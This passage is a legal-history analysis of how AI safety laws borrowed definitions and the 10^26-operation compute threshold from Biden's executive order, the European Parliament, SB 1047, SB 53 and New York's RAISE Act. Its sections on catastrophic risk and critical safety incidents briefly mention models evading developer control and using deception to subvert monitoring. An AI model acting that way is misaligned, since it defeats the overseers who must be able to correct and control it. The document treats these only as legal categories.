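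The text of the new draft also shows that it was based on the 2023 bill. The code at its head, "118H6881", refers to that bill, H.R. 6881 of the 118th Congress. A paragraph on updating the thresholds lets the FTC change "the number of monthly output instances" in the first test for covered companies. The first test counted outputs in the 2023 bill, but it is now the risk clause, and the draft no longer counts outputs.

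The sentence on safeguards has also lost its function. Beyer's drafters left it in the definition of a foundation model, which no longer includes a condition on dangerous abilities, and did not repeat it beside the risk clause. A company could therefore argue that its safeguards keep its model from posing a significant risk, which is the argument the sentence was written to exclude. This would matter only to a company that met none of the other three tests.

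### The Commerce Department's proposed rule

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers export controls, sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. On 11 September it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). Companies would report every quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the next six months. A company that no longer met the reporting conditions would have to keep filing until it had confirmed seven times that nothing had changed.

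In its introduction to the rule, the bureau quotes the order's definition word for word but leaves out the three examples that follow. It then explains that the reporting duty is meant for dual-use foundation models "that meet technical conditions issued by the Department". Under this wording, a model must meet both the definition and the technical conditions. The order's default had applied to "any model" above the thresholds, so the change could have exempted a specialised biological model that was not trained on broad data from reporting.

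The law firm Akin Gump's summary, *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, gives the threshold for models as more than 10^26 "computational operations" and mentions no separate figure for biological data. The bureau kept the capacity threshold for clusters at 10^20 operations per second but raised the networking threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would have excluded clusters with slower connections.

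In the order's definition, high performance at certain tasks is a danger, but the bureau also regarded it as an asset that the armed forces might lack. The bureau's authority to collect the information came from the Defense Production Act, which lets the president gather information about industries important to national defence. The introduction accordingly describes dual-use foundation models as something that makers of military equipment and cybersecurity software will need. The government would use the reports partly to decide whether to stimulate the development of such models.

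The bureau also copied the order inexactly. It says section 4.2(a)(i) of the order requires four kinds of information, but the order lists three. The bureau added the fourth, a catch-all for other information about safety, reliability or national security risks.

### California's SB 1047

The evidence that California's SB 1047 copied the compute threshold in Biden's order is unusually direct. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for a hearing on 2 April 2024, describes the order's reporting duties and then states that the bill "uses the same threshold".

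The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), as passed by the legislature, shares a run of 14 words with section 4.2(b) of the executive order, from "trained using a quantity of computing power" to "floating-point operations". Its definition of a computing cluster also follows the order's, including the unusual phrase "transitively connected". But the drafters removed the requirement that the machines be in one data centre, so a developer could not avoid the definition by spreading a cluster over two sites.

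The committee also quotes Senator Wiener's reasons for the 10^26 threshold. He said that average performance rises predictably with training compute, and that the largest existing models had probably used about 10^25 operations. Tests of those models had shown warning signs but no hazardous abilities, so he argued that it was reasonable to begin mandatory testing at the next order of magnitude. This is a better justification than the executive order gives, but it supports a threshold somewhere above 10^25, not 10^26 specifically.

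SB 1047 used the category "covered model" rather than "foundation model". Any AI model that met the bill's numerical tests could be a covered model, whether or not it was trained on broad data or had general abilities. The tests changed as the bill moved through the legislature.

| Version | Newly trained model | Fine-tuned version of a covered model |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | More than 10^26 operations, or similar performance on common benchmarks | No separate threshold |
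| June 2024 | More than 10^26 operations and a cost above $100 million | At least 3 × 10^25 operations |
| August 2024, as passed | As in June | At least 3 × 10^25 operations and a cost above $10 million |

The March version's performance test addressed the fear that developers would learn to build equally capable models with less compute. It originally compared a model with one trained using 10^26 operations "in 2024". The date would have fixed the standard, so more and more models would have met it as training methods improved. Wiener agreed to delete the date, which he had meant to remove in an earlier round of amendments. Without it, the standard would have risen as the best models improved.

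By June the bill had dropped the performance test and added the cost test. Developers would estimate the cost of training from average market prices for cloud computing when training began. In a statement published by the California State Senate, Wiener's office said that a model at the compute threshold would already cost more than $100 million to train. On that estimate, the cost test would have excluded almost no models at first and had an effect only later.

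At $100 million for 10^26 operations, one dollar buys 10^18 operations. If the price halved, a model would need 2 × 10^26 operations to be covered, and if the price fell by 90%, it would need 10^27. Inflation adjustments would have raised the dollar threshold at the same time. The cost test would therefore have kept the law focused on the biggest spenders, whatever cheaper models could do by then. The original version of New York's RAISE Act later paired the same figures of $100 million and 10^26 operations.

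The bill's sponsors wanted this protection for smaller companies. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis from June, stresses that only the legislature could change the cost figure. A state agency could change the compute thresholds by regulation from 2027. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, compares this power with the Commerce Department's discretion under Biden's order. Under both the bill and the order, the original numbers applied until the agency replaced them.

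SB 1047 also used the order's three examples of danger, but in its duties for developers rather than in its definition of covered models. Developers of covered models had to test for "critical harms" and take reasonable care to prevent them. The list of these harms includes mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and serious crimes by a model acting with limited human oversight. A company could thus work out whether the bill applied without first establishing that its model was dangerous.

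### The rule for fine-tuned models

A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model above the thresholds became the developer of a new covered model and took over responsibility for it. If the fine-tuning stayed below the thresholds, the original developer remained responsible for "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies and some altered ones.

California's fine-tuning threshold was fixed at 30% of 10^26 operations. The European Commission adopted a similar share, one-third, for the AI Act a year later, but measured it against the original model's training compute. Under California's fixed threshold, additional training worth only 3% of the original compute would have been enough to shift responsibility for a covered model trained with 10^27 operations.

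The Assembly committee was concerned instead about how much modification the original developer would have to answer for. It cited leaked and possibly unreliable figures that put GPT-4's training data at 13 trillion tokens, so 30 per cent of the model's training compute would correspond to about 4 trillion tokens. OpenAI had also said that fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens, begins to change how its models behave. The larger amount is some 20 million times the smaller. The original developer would have been answerable for everything that others did to its model between those two amounts, and the committee doubted that any developer could guarantee safety on those terms.

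The final amendments created a gap, probably by accident. The legislature applied the $10 million cost test to both fine-tuned covered models and fine-tuned derivatives. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for less than $10 million was neither a covered model nor a derivative, yet cheap fine-tuning is how most people would remove a model's safeguards. Developers still had to assess the risks of later modifications when they tested the original model.

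### The objections and the veto

A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that companies could not tell what the threshold in the March definition meant in practice and that the number would be obsolete within a year. It also argued that the definition equated size with risk, and so would miss small malicious models while imposing heavy costs on large, responsible ones.

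The Senate committee partly agreed. It found the performance test unclear and asked who would decide which benchmarks counted as commonly used. The Assembly committee doubted the 10^26 figure. It reasoned that better data and design might one day make a 10^25 model capable of critical harm, and that in five years 10^26 models might look harmless next to others a thousand times as large. It also noted that the EU had chosen 10^25. It chose to keep the figure and let the agency revise it.

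The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August 2024 and the Senate the next day. Newsom returned it unsigned on 29 September. The definition was central to his decision, and he wrote in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) that the key question was whether to regulate models according to the cost and computation of developing them or according to their actual risks.

He rejected the bill's approach for two main reasons. It covered only the most expensive and largest models, which could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous or more so. It also took no account of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, so strict standards would apply even to a large system's most basic functions.

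These reasons call for opposite changes, since concern about small models would widen the definition and concern about harmless uses of large models would narrow it. A definition based on use could in principle address both. The European Commission's original AI Act proposal took this approach, before ChatGPT exposed its limits. But such a definition fits poorly with the harms that SB 1047 addressed, because a model that can help to make a biological weapon presents that risk even if its developer sells it as a writing assistant.

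Newsom's point about specialised models was stronger. Biden's order had at least one provision that addressed it, a lower threshold for models trained on biological data, but Wiener's bill did not copy that provision.

The governor agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and he accepted that a California-only approach might be justified if Congress did nothing. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations but has no training-cost test.

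### South Korea's threshold

South Korea's AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024 and in force since January 2026, imposes safety duties on AI systems trained with more than a certain amount of compute. The Act leaves the amount to a presidential decree, and the government set it at 10^26 operations.

The Korean decree's threshold matches the order's, but a matching number is much weaker evidence of copying than a matching phrase. A government looking for a round power of ten near the top of the current range has only two or three to choose from, so a coincidence is quite possible. If the Korean drafters did borrow the figure, they could have taken it from a text other than Biden's order. When they were preparing the decree in 2025, the order was no longer in force, and legislators in California and New York were using the same figure. It is plausible that American texts influenced the choice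 of 10^26 over the EU's 10^25, but the figure alone is not enough to establish which one, if any, the drafters followed.

### The revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. According to the notes to the US Code in Counsel Stack's *Definitions*, he did so through a clause in Executive Order 14148. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he told officials to review all agency actions taken under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with his policy of American dominance in AI. The revocation also removed the instruction behind the Commerce Department's reporting rule, which was still only a proposal.

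The revocation did not affect the wording of the copies, because their drafters had written out the borrowed text in full. A law that merely referred to the order's definition of "dual-use foundation model" would now depend on a revoked document. Biden's order itself borrowed by reference more safely when it defined "artificial intelligence" by citing a section of a 2020 statute. That statute is still in force, and Trump's Executive Order 14179 cites the same section.

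The texts that copied the 10^26 threshold left out the procedure for updating it. In Biden's order, the figure applied only until the Secretary of Commerce defined better conditions, which the Secretary then had to update regularly. That duty ended with the order, so any text that still uses the figure needs its own procedure for changing it.

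## California's SB 53 of 2025 combines the two sources

SB 53 combines two lines of drafting that began in 2023. Its definition of "foundation model" closely follows the European Parliament's, and its threshold of 10^26 operations comes from Biden's executive order, most likely through Senator Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047. Neither source had legal force when Governor Newsom signed the act on 29 September 2025. Parliament's definition had never become law, and President Trump had revoked the order on 20 January, thirteen days after Wiener introduced SB 53.

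### The definitions beside their sources

The definitions are in section 22757.11 of California's Business and Professions Code, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces.

| Part of the definitions | Earlier text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation model: data | "trained on broad data at scale" (Parliament) | "Trained on a broad data set" |
| Foundation model: generality | "designed for generality of output" (Parliament) | Same |
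| Foundation model: adaptability | "can be adapted to a wide range of distinctive tasks" (Parliament) | "Adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks" |
| Frontier model: threshold | "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations" (executive order) | Same |
| Frontier model: later training | (nothing) | Counts toward the threshold |
| Frontier developer | Companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, potential dual-use foundation models (executive order) | A person who has trained or begun to train a frontier model |
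| Large frontier developer | (nothing) | Revenue above $500 million in the preceding year, including affiliates |

California's drafters changed little in Parliament's three conditions. They cut "at scale", wrote "a broad data set" for "broad data", and shortened "can be adapted" to "adaptable". "At scale" had been the only reference to size in Parliament's definition. SB 53 hardly needs it, because its definition of "frontier model" sets a size threshold. Without it, however, a foundation model can be of any size, which matters where the act uses that term alone. For example, the act encourages frontier developers to report serious incidents involving foundation models below the threshold.

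Combining the two sources produced a narrower category than either had. The order applied its threshold to "any model", and SB 1047 also covered any AI model that met its numerical tests. Under SB 53, a frontier model must also be a foundation model. If a company used more than 10^26 operations to train a model only on protein sequences, the order would have required a report, but SB 53 probably would not cover the model. For now the added requirement excludes very little, since companies that spend so much on training mostly build general models.

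The threshold clause shares a run of 17 words with the order, three more than SB 1047 does, but the bill's earlier versions suggest that the drafters did not go back to the order itself. In July the threshold was part of the definition of a "large developer", and the shared run began only at "using a quantity of computing power". The drafters added "model that was trained" in September, when they moved the threshold into the definition of a model, where almost anyone would write those words. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, notes that the threshold matches one of those in SB 1047 and is ten times the EU's, but does not mention the order in that comparison.

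SB 53's definition of an "artificial intelligence model" also reuses wording from a third source. It describes an "engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs. SB 1047 had used the same words to define "artificial intelligence", and they closely follow the definition of an AI system by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. California thus defines a model as a kind of system, whereas the AI Act treats a model as one component of a system.

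The act defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" above the threshold, so a half-finished model may not yet be one. Its definition of "frontier developer" therefore includes a person who has begun training a model and "intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. Biden's order also applied to companies before they had finished a model.

### Where the three conditions came from

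Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, traces the definition of "foundation model" to the Stanford paper and sees probable European influence on the condition on generality. She does not cite a drafter or a drafting document for this. Her commentary is in the 2026 edition of the collection by Lenhart and colleagues, *Defining Technologies of our Time AI 2026* (Adams, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in July 2026, ten months after Newsom signed the act.

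Her account requires more changes to the text than the alternative does. A drafter who started from the Stanford paper would have had to delete self-supervision, add a condition on generality and replace "downstream" with "distinctive". Parliament had already made all three changes in Amendment 168, so a drafter who started from its definition would have needed only the small edits described above.

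Bogen also misquotes the condition on generality as "designed to produce a generality of outputs", which obscures the act's match with Parliament's definition. Both use the phrase "designed for generality of output".

In July, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection paraphrased the bill's definition, describing foundation models as designed for "general-purpose outputs" and adaptable to "a variety of distinct tasks". They replaced both of the unusual phrases that the definition shares with Parliament's text. This makes it less likely that a Californian drafter arrived at those phrases independently.

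No drafter, sponsor or committee staff member appears to have explained publicly where the three conditions came from. The closest to an explanation is a sentence in the July analysis: the bill "draws inspiration from SB 1047, EU AI Act, and the Working Group report". The working group was the panel of experts that Newsom convened after he vetoed SB 1047. The rest of the sentence is about how each source emphasises flexibility in deciding a policy's scope, so it concerns how the definition can change over time, not its wording.

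The staff prepared another analysis for a hearing on 11 September, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). They repeated the statement about inspiration but left out the part about flexibility. Read alone, the September version looks like an admission that the definitions have a European source. Even on that reading, the source would be the AI Act as a whole, and the Act's final definition of a general-purpose model does not contain "generality of output".

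Three advocacy organisations sponsored the bill: Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) prints a letter in which Secure AI Project and its allies trace many provisions to their sources. They credit the working group's report for the transparency and incident-reporting rules, and say that some required parts of the safety protocols mirror a Stanford index of developers' transparency. They do not discuss the source of the definition of "foundation model".

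People close to the bill certainly knew the Stanford definition, since Rishi Bommasani is the first named author of both the 2021 paper and the working group's report. Yet SB 53 departs from the Stanford wording in the same places as Parliament did, so the drafters most probably used Parliament's definition or a later document that repeated it. Bogen is right that the wording goes back to Stanford, but she leaves out the text in between.

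### The order's dangerous abilities under "catastrophic risk"

Biden's order made dangerous abilities part of its definition of a dual-use foundation model. SB 53 puts a similar list under "catastrophic risk", outside its definition of a frontier model, so the law can cover a model that presents none of these risks, as under SB 1047. The list helps determine what a large frontier developer's safety framework must address and which incidents a developer must report.

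| Danger | Executive Order 14110 | SB 53, March 2025 | SB 53, early July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Making it much easier for non-experts to obtain or use them | Creation and release of such a weapon | "Expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing one | As in July |
| Cyberattacks | Enabling powerful attacks by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses | Any cyberattack | Conducting or assisting in one | One that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight |
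| Other crimes | (nothing) | Conduct with limited human intervention that would breach the Penal Code | Extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight |
| Loss of control | Evading human control or oversight by deception | Evading the control of the developer or user | Same | Same |

SB 53 also sets a minimum level of harm, which the order did not. A catastrophic risk must be a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The threshold for deaths or serious injuries was 100 until the mid-July amendments.

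The drafters narrowed the item on cyberattacks the most. The early July version required only that a model could assist in an attack. The enacted text requires the model to carry out the attack with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The order's example covered automated tools regardless of who directed them. If a criminal gang used a frontier model to find weaknesses in a power grid and then directed the attack itself, the model would fit the order's example but probably not California's item.

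The item on crimes comes from SB 1047, whose list of critical harms also covered crimes by a model acting with limited human oversight. The order, unlike SB 1047, listed evasion of control separately, but AI safety researchers had discussed loss of control for years, so the drafters could have taken the idea from many other sources. SB 53 specifies that the control is the developer's or user's, which the order left open.

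The order's reference to deception reappears in SB 53's definition of a "critical safety incident". One kind of incident is a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert monitoring or controls, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The definition excludes such behaviour in tests that developers design to provoke it. Without this exception, a company that tested thoroughly might have had to report its own experiments.

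### How the definitions changed between February and September

LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), a legislative database's record of the bill, lists amendments on seven dates between February and September. The bill's subject was originally "Artificial intelligence: frontier models". The 27 February version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) changed it to "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers". CalCompute was a proposed public computing cluster, and the whistleblower rules would protect employees who reported dangers at AI companies. For several months, the bill's definitions mainly determined which companies' employees would be protected.

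| Version | Test for the main duties | Models that the duties covered | Power to change the scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 March | Trained a foundation model with at least $100 million of computing power | Foundation models | (nothing) |
| 8 July | Trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations | Foundation models | Attorney General, by regulation |
| Amendments of 16 July | As before, counting later training, and revenue above $100 million | Foundation models | Attorney General |
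| 2 September | As before, but revenue above $500 million | Foundation models | Attorney General |
| 5 September, as enacted | More than 10^26 operations for basic duties, and also revenue above $500 million for the full set | Frontier models | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |

SB 1047 had required both a training cost above $100 million and more than 10^26 operations. SB 53's drafters first used only the cost test. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis, described the resulting definition of a developer as narrow. By 8 July the drafters had switched to the compute threshold, and the bill also contained the three conditions for a foundation model.

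The July amendments then introduced a different figure of $100 million, for the developer's annual revenue. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had recently mentioned this threshold when describing its own proposal for transparency rules. The committee wanted to spare smaller startups. By 2 September the drafters had raised the figure to $500 million.

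The two figures evidently confused people. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an Assembly floor analysis of the September version, includes an objection from the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, to the bill's "$100,000,000 compute cost threshold". The drafters had removed that threshold at least eight weeks earlier. The analysis also begins by describing a duty on operators of computing clusters to collect information about customers, but its list of the bill's main provisions omits that duty. SB 1047 had contained a similar duty, so the staff probably reused a sentence from an analysis of the earlier bill. Summaries like this are a poor guide to what the bill contained on a given date.

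The same July amendments deleted a proposed finding that a threshold of 10^26 operations captured the current frontier and covered only developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars. The enacted findings mention in general terms sparing smaller companies behind the frontier, but include no reason for choosing 10^26.

#### Models below the threshold

Until September, the bill made a company a "large developer" if it trained one model above the threshold, but the company's duties also covered its other foundation models. The company had to publish a safety protocol and could leave out models that posed no material catastrophic risk if it explained why. On 5 September the drafters replaced "foundation model" with "frontier model" in most of the duties, so those duties now cover only models above the threshold.

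The change also narrowed the definition of "catastrophic risk", which in July meant a risk from a foundation model and now means a risk from a frontier model. A small model that helped someone make a biological weapon would therefore not present a catastrophic risk in the legal sense. In the act's findings, the Legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose such dangers in the future, and that further legislation may then be necessary. Newsom had raised a similar concern about small models when he vetoed SB 1047.

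#### Companies below the revenue threshold

One of the September changes widened the bill, although the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists it among those that narrowed the bill in response to opponents. After the July amendments, a company below the revenue threshold was not a large developer and had none of the transparency duties. The September amendments created the category of "frontier developer", which gives such companies basic transparency and incident-reporting duties.

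The drafters introduced the terms "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" only eight days before the bill's final passage. The Assembly approved the bill by 59 votes to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 29 to 8 the next day. The committee warned that some organisations might not have had time to update their positions.

Legislative staff had often treated "foundation" and "frontier" models as two names for the largest systems. In its September analysis, the Assembly committee also equated frontier models with "general purpose AI", the European term, which covers many much smaller models. The enacted definitions are clearer, making frontier models a small part of the broad class of foundation models.

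#### The Attorney General's power

Under the July version, the Attorney General could redefine "large developer" by regulation starting in 2027. The statutory definition would stay in force until a regulation replaced it. The new definition could cover only well-resourced developers at the frontier. If the Attorney General concluded that smaller or less advanced developers posed a substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General would instead send the Legislature a proposal.

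The final amendments removed this power. The Department of Technology, which oversees the state government's computer projects, now recommends changes, and only the Legislature can make them. This makes SB 53 slower to update than SB 1047, which would have let a state agency revise its compute thresholds, and the AI Act, whose threshold the European Commission can change without new legislation.

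### What the California Report advised on thresholds

Newsom's working group published its *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace led the group. It did not endorse any particular bill or recommend 10^26 operations as a threshold.

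The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes passages in which the working group argues against relying on one threshold for every purpose. Thresholds differ in how early a company can tell that it will meet them, how easy they are to measure and whether outsiders can check the result. The group cites the AI Act as a more flexible approach, because the Commission can consider factors other than the compute threshold, such as dataset size, test performance and the number of users.

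The group had reservations about compute thresholds. It wrote that if governments use them at all, the thresholds may work best as "an initial filter to cheaply screen for entities that may warrant greater scrutiny". It thought compute might still be the most attractive measure of cost, because dataset size and spending are hard to compare between companies. It also advised lawmakers to make sure they could update the numbers and replace the measures altogether.

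SB 53 follows this advice only in part. The committee cited the passage about an initial filter when it added the revenue test, so the bill no longer depended on compute alone. But revenue measures a company's resources rather than the danger of its model, so a startup with a very capable frontier model and little revenue has fewer duties than a large company with a less capable one. The European system is closer to the group's idea because officials there can examine an individual model's abilities.

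The advice on updating had more influence while the Attorney General still had power over the scope. The sponsors wrote in their letter that the Attorney General would consider the same factors the report had described. Those factors remained after the September amendments, but they now guide only the Department of Technology's recommendations.

Bogen nevertheless reports that critics were less vocal about this threshold than about earlier compute-based proposals. She thinks this is probably because other prominent bills had used similar or cruder tests, and because SB 53 provides for regular reviews. If she is right, copying a familiar number made the definition easier to pass, although neither reason shows that the number is a good one.

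### Training after the original run

California's main addition to the threshold is that later training counts. The total includes the original training run and any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model's successful attempts at tasks) or "other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. The committee's amendments of 16 July added this rule.

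The effect is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose that a company trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total is:

7 × 10^25 + 4 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26

The company has made a frontier model, even though neither stage reaches the threshold on its own. SB 1047 had no equivalent rule for adding the stages together. Its lower fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 applied only when the starting model was a covered model, and this one would not have been.

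The total can also grow over time. A model that starts at 8 × 10^25 operations and receives another 5 × 10^24 in each monthly update reaches exactly 10^26 after four updates, and the fifth makes it a frontier model. If that update counts as a new model or a substantial modification, the developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases the updated model.

Bogen regards the rule as an improvement because research increasingly shows that training after the first run can greatly affect what a model can do. A threshold that measured only the first run would encourage companies to move computation to later stages. But the rule raises questions about whose computation counts when one company modifies another's model, and about how it applies to distillation.

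### The yearly review and alignment with federal law

Section 22757.14 requires the Department of Technology to assess recent evidence every year and recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Its first report to the Legislature is due by 1 January 2027. The aim is for the first two definitions to keep up with the frontier and for the third to cover well-resourced companies.

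The department must take five things into account:

- thresholds in international standards and in federal law, regulations or guidance on catastrophic risk,
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies,
- whether a company can tell before training or release that the act will apply to it,
- how complicated it is to determine who is covered, and
- whether people outside the company can verify the answer.

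The last three criteria closely match the properties the California Report used to compare thresholds. Training compute does well on the first of these but badly on the last, and a test of dangerous abilities does badly on the first. Revenue is easier to check if a company publishes its accounts. The criteria therefore tend to favour the kind of measure the act already has, although the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expected that the department could also recommend tests based on abilities.

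The drafters took this list from the Attorney General's instructions in the July version and added a clause under which the department "shall align with" any definition in a federal statute or regulation, as far as the act's own purposes allow. The July version would only have required the Attorney General to consider federal thresholds.

This clause applies only to the department's recommendations, which the Legislature can reject, so California's definition would not change automatically if Congress adopted another one. The department also has some discretion. If a federal definition covered only models trained with more than 10^28 operations, for instance, the department could reasonably conclude that alignment would leave out models that California meant to cover. The clause mentions only laws and regulations, so the department would have to consider federal guidance but would not have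 to follow it. Biden's order might not have qualified even before its revocation, since an executive order is not a statute or, in the usual sense, a regulation.

The review also leaves out the definition of "foundation model". The department must advise on the threshold that originated in Biden's order and on the revenue test, but it is not instructed to reconsider the three conditions that match Parliament's definition. The Legislature can amend those conditions at any time, but no review of them is scheduled.

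## New York replaces its own definition with California's, 2025 to 2026

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 12 June 2025, three months before California's legislature passed SB 53. The act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, had its own definition of a frontier model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that the legislature rewrite it, and the rewritten act uses California's definitions almost word for word. The copying is well documented, so there is little need to infer it from odd phrases. Comparing the act's two versions also shows how the borrowing changed the law's coverage.

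### The definition of June 2025

Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a frontier model was either of the following:

- an AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a "compute cost" above $100 million, or
- a model made by "knowledge distillation" from such a model, at a compute cost above $5 million.

Knowledge distillation meant any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. The smaller model did not have to reach 10^26 operations itself.

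| Part of the June text | Earlier text that matches | What New York changed |
|---|---|---|
| "Artificial intelligence model" | Executive Order 14110 | Added whole information systems to the order's "component of an information system" |
| More than 10^26 operations | Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047 | Made "integer or floating-point operations" an example of "computational operations" |
| Cost above $100 million | SB 1047 | Counted only "the final training run", at published US prices |
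| "Critical harm" | SB 1047 | Set the minimum at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| Distilled models | (nothing) | New |
| Total spending on frontier models | (nothing) | New |

The cost test almost certainly came from SB 1047. New York used the same $100 million threshold and the same method of pricing computation, at average cloud prices when training starts. The shared method is the stronger evidence, since two drafters could easily both pick $100 million. The June text had no "foundation model" category and used none of the European Parliament's wording. Any AI model could qualify, whether or not it was general-purpose.

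The duties applied only to a "large developer", meaning a person that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes this as annual spending, but the bill set no time period, so spending from all years would have counted.

The spending test made no difference for most companies, because a company that had trained a frontier model of the first kind had, by definition, already spent more than $100 million on it. The test mattered only for companies whose frontier models were all distilled. A startup that distilled other companies' models for $6 million each would have become a large developer with its seventeenth model. The distillation clause therefore mainly extended the duties of the biggest developers to the smaller versions of their own models.

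An earlier New York State Senate print of the bill had put the $5 million figure in the test for large developers. The law firm Cooley's comparison, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), still attributes that test to the act Hochul signed in December. It also says the act included independent audits and whistleblower protections. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that legislators had removed both before they passed the bill.

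### The governor's condition

In New York, a governor who dislikes part of a bill can negotiate a chapter amendment. The governor signs the original bill, and legislative leaders introduce a second one that makes the agreed changes. The changes can be technical corrections or, as in this case, a replacement of the whole text.

Hochul's first offer copied California's SB 53 nearly verbatim, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). She reportedly threatened to veto the bill if the sponsors refused, according to MultiState. After a stalemate, the sponsors accepted California's text as the base and negotiated some stricter duties back in. Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025.

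The New York State Senate (2026) printed its version of the amendment, S8828, on 8 January. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, dates final passage to 11 March and Hochul's signature to 27 March. S8828 repeals the article that the June bill had added to the General Business Law and adds a new one with the same number and title.

The amendment also moved the effective date to 1 January 2027. The June bill had set it at the ninetieth day after the act became law, which was 19 March 2026. On a literal reading, New York's own definition was in force for eight days before Hochul signed the replacement, though there is no sign that anyone applied it.

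### The two texts side by side

The Californian wording below is from the copy of SB 53 in AGORA.

| Element | California, SB 53 | New York, S8828 |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation model: data | "Trained on a broad data set" | Same |
| Foundation model: generality | "Designed for generality of output" | Same |
| Foundation model: tasks | "Adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks" | Same |
| Frontier model | A foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" | Same |
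| Later training | Counts toward the threshold | Same |
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or "initiated the training of", a frontier model | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $500 million in the preceding year, including affiliates | Same |
| "Person" | Not defined in this list | Individuals, companies and other nongovernmental organisations |
| Territory | No express limit | Models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York" |
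| Universities | No exemption | Exempt for academic research, if they are in New York |

In the first seven rows, New York's drafters changed little except capitalization, cross-references and number formatting. The sentence on later training shares 27 consecutive words with California's, a far longer match than any between SB 53 and Parliament's definition. New York law now also contains Parliament's phrases "generality of output" and "distinctive tasks", but only because New York copied California.

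The definitions match so closely that one commentator has mixed up the texts. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (2026) puts the phrase "computational operations (e.g., integer or floating-point operations)" in the California column, but the phrase comes from New York's June text, and neither law now contains it.

New York also copied California's definition of "catastrophic risk", including a list of crimes that a model might commit without human oversight. The list ends with "theft, including theft by false pretense". New York's penal law generally calls this offence larceny, and treats both false pretenses and extortion as ways of committing it. The June text had referred to crimes "specified in the penal law", which fit New York's law better.

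### The repeated findings

The June bill had no legislative findings. S8828 has ten, each corresponding to one of the sixteen in SB 53, in the same order. The second finding lists AI's potential benefits for New Yorkers as "advances in medicine, wildfire forecasting and prevention, and climate modeling". California's list is the same except that it has "climate science" instead of "climate modeling".

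Wildfires are a much bigger concern in California than in New York, though New York has them too, and a New York drafter working from scratch would be unlikely to list them second, right after medicine. The first finding, that New York "is leading the world in artificial intelligence innovation and research", suggests copying just as strongly, because California had already made that claim about itself in the same words.

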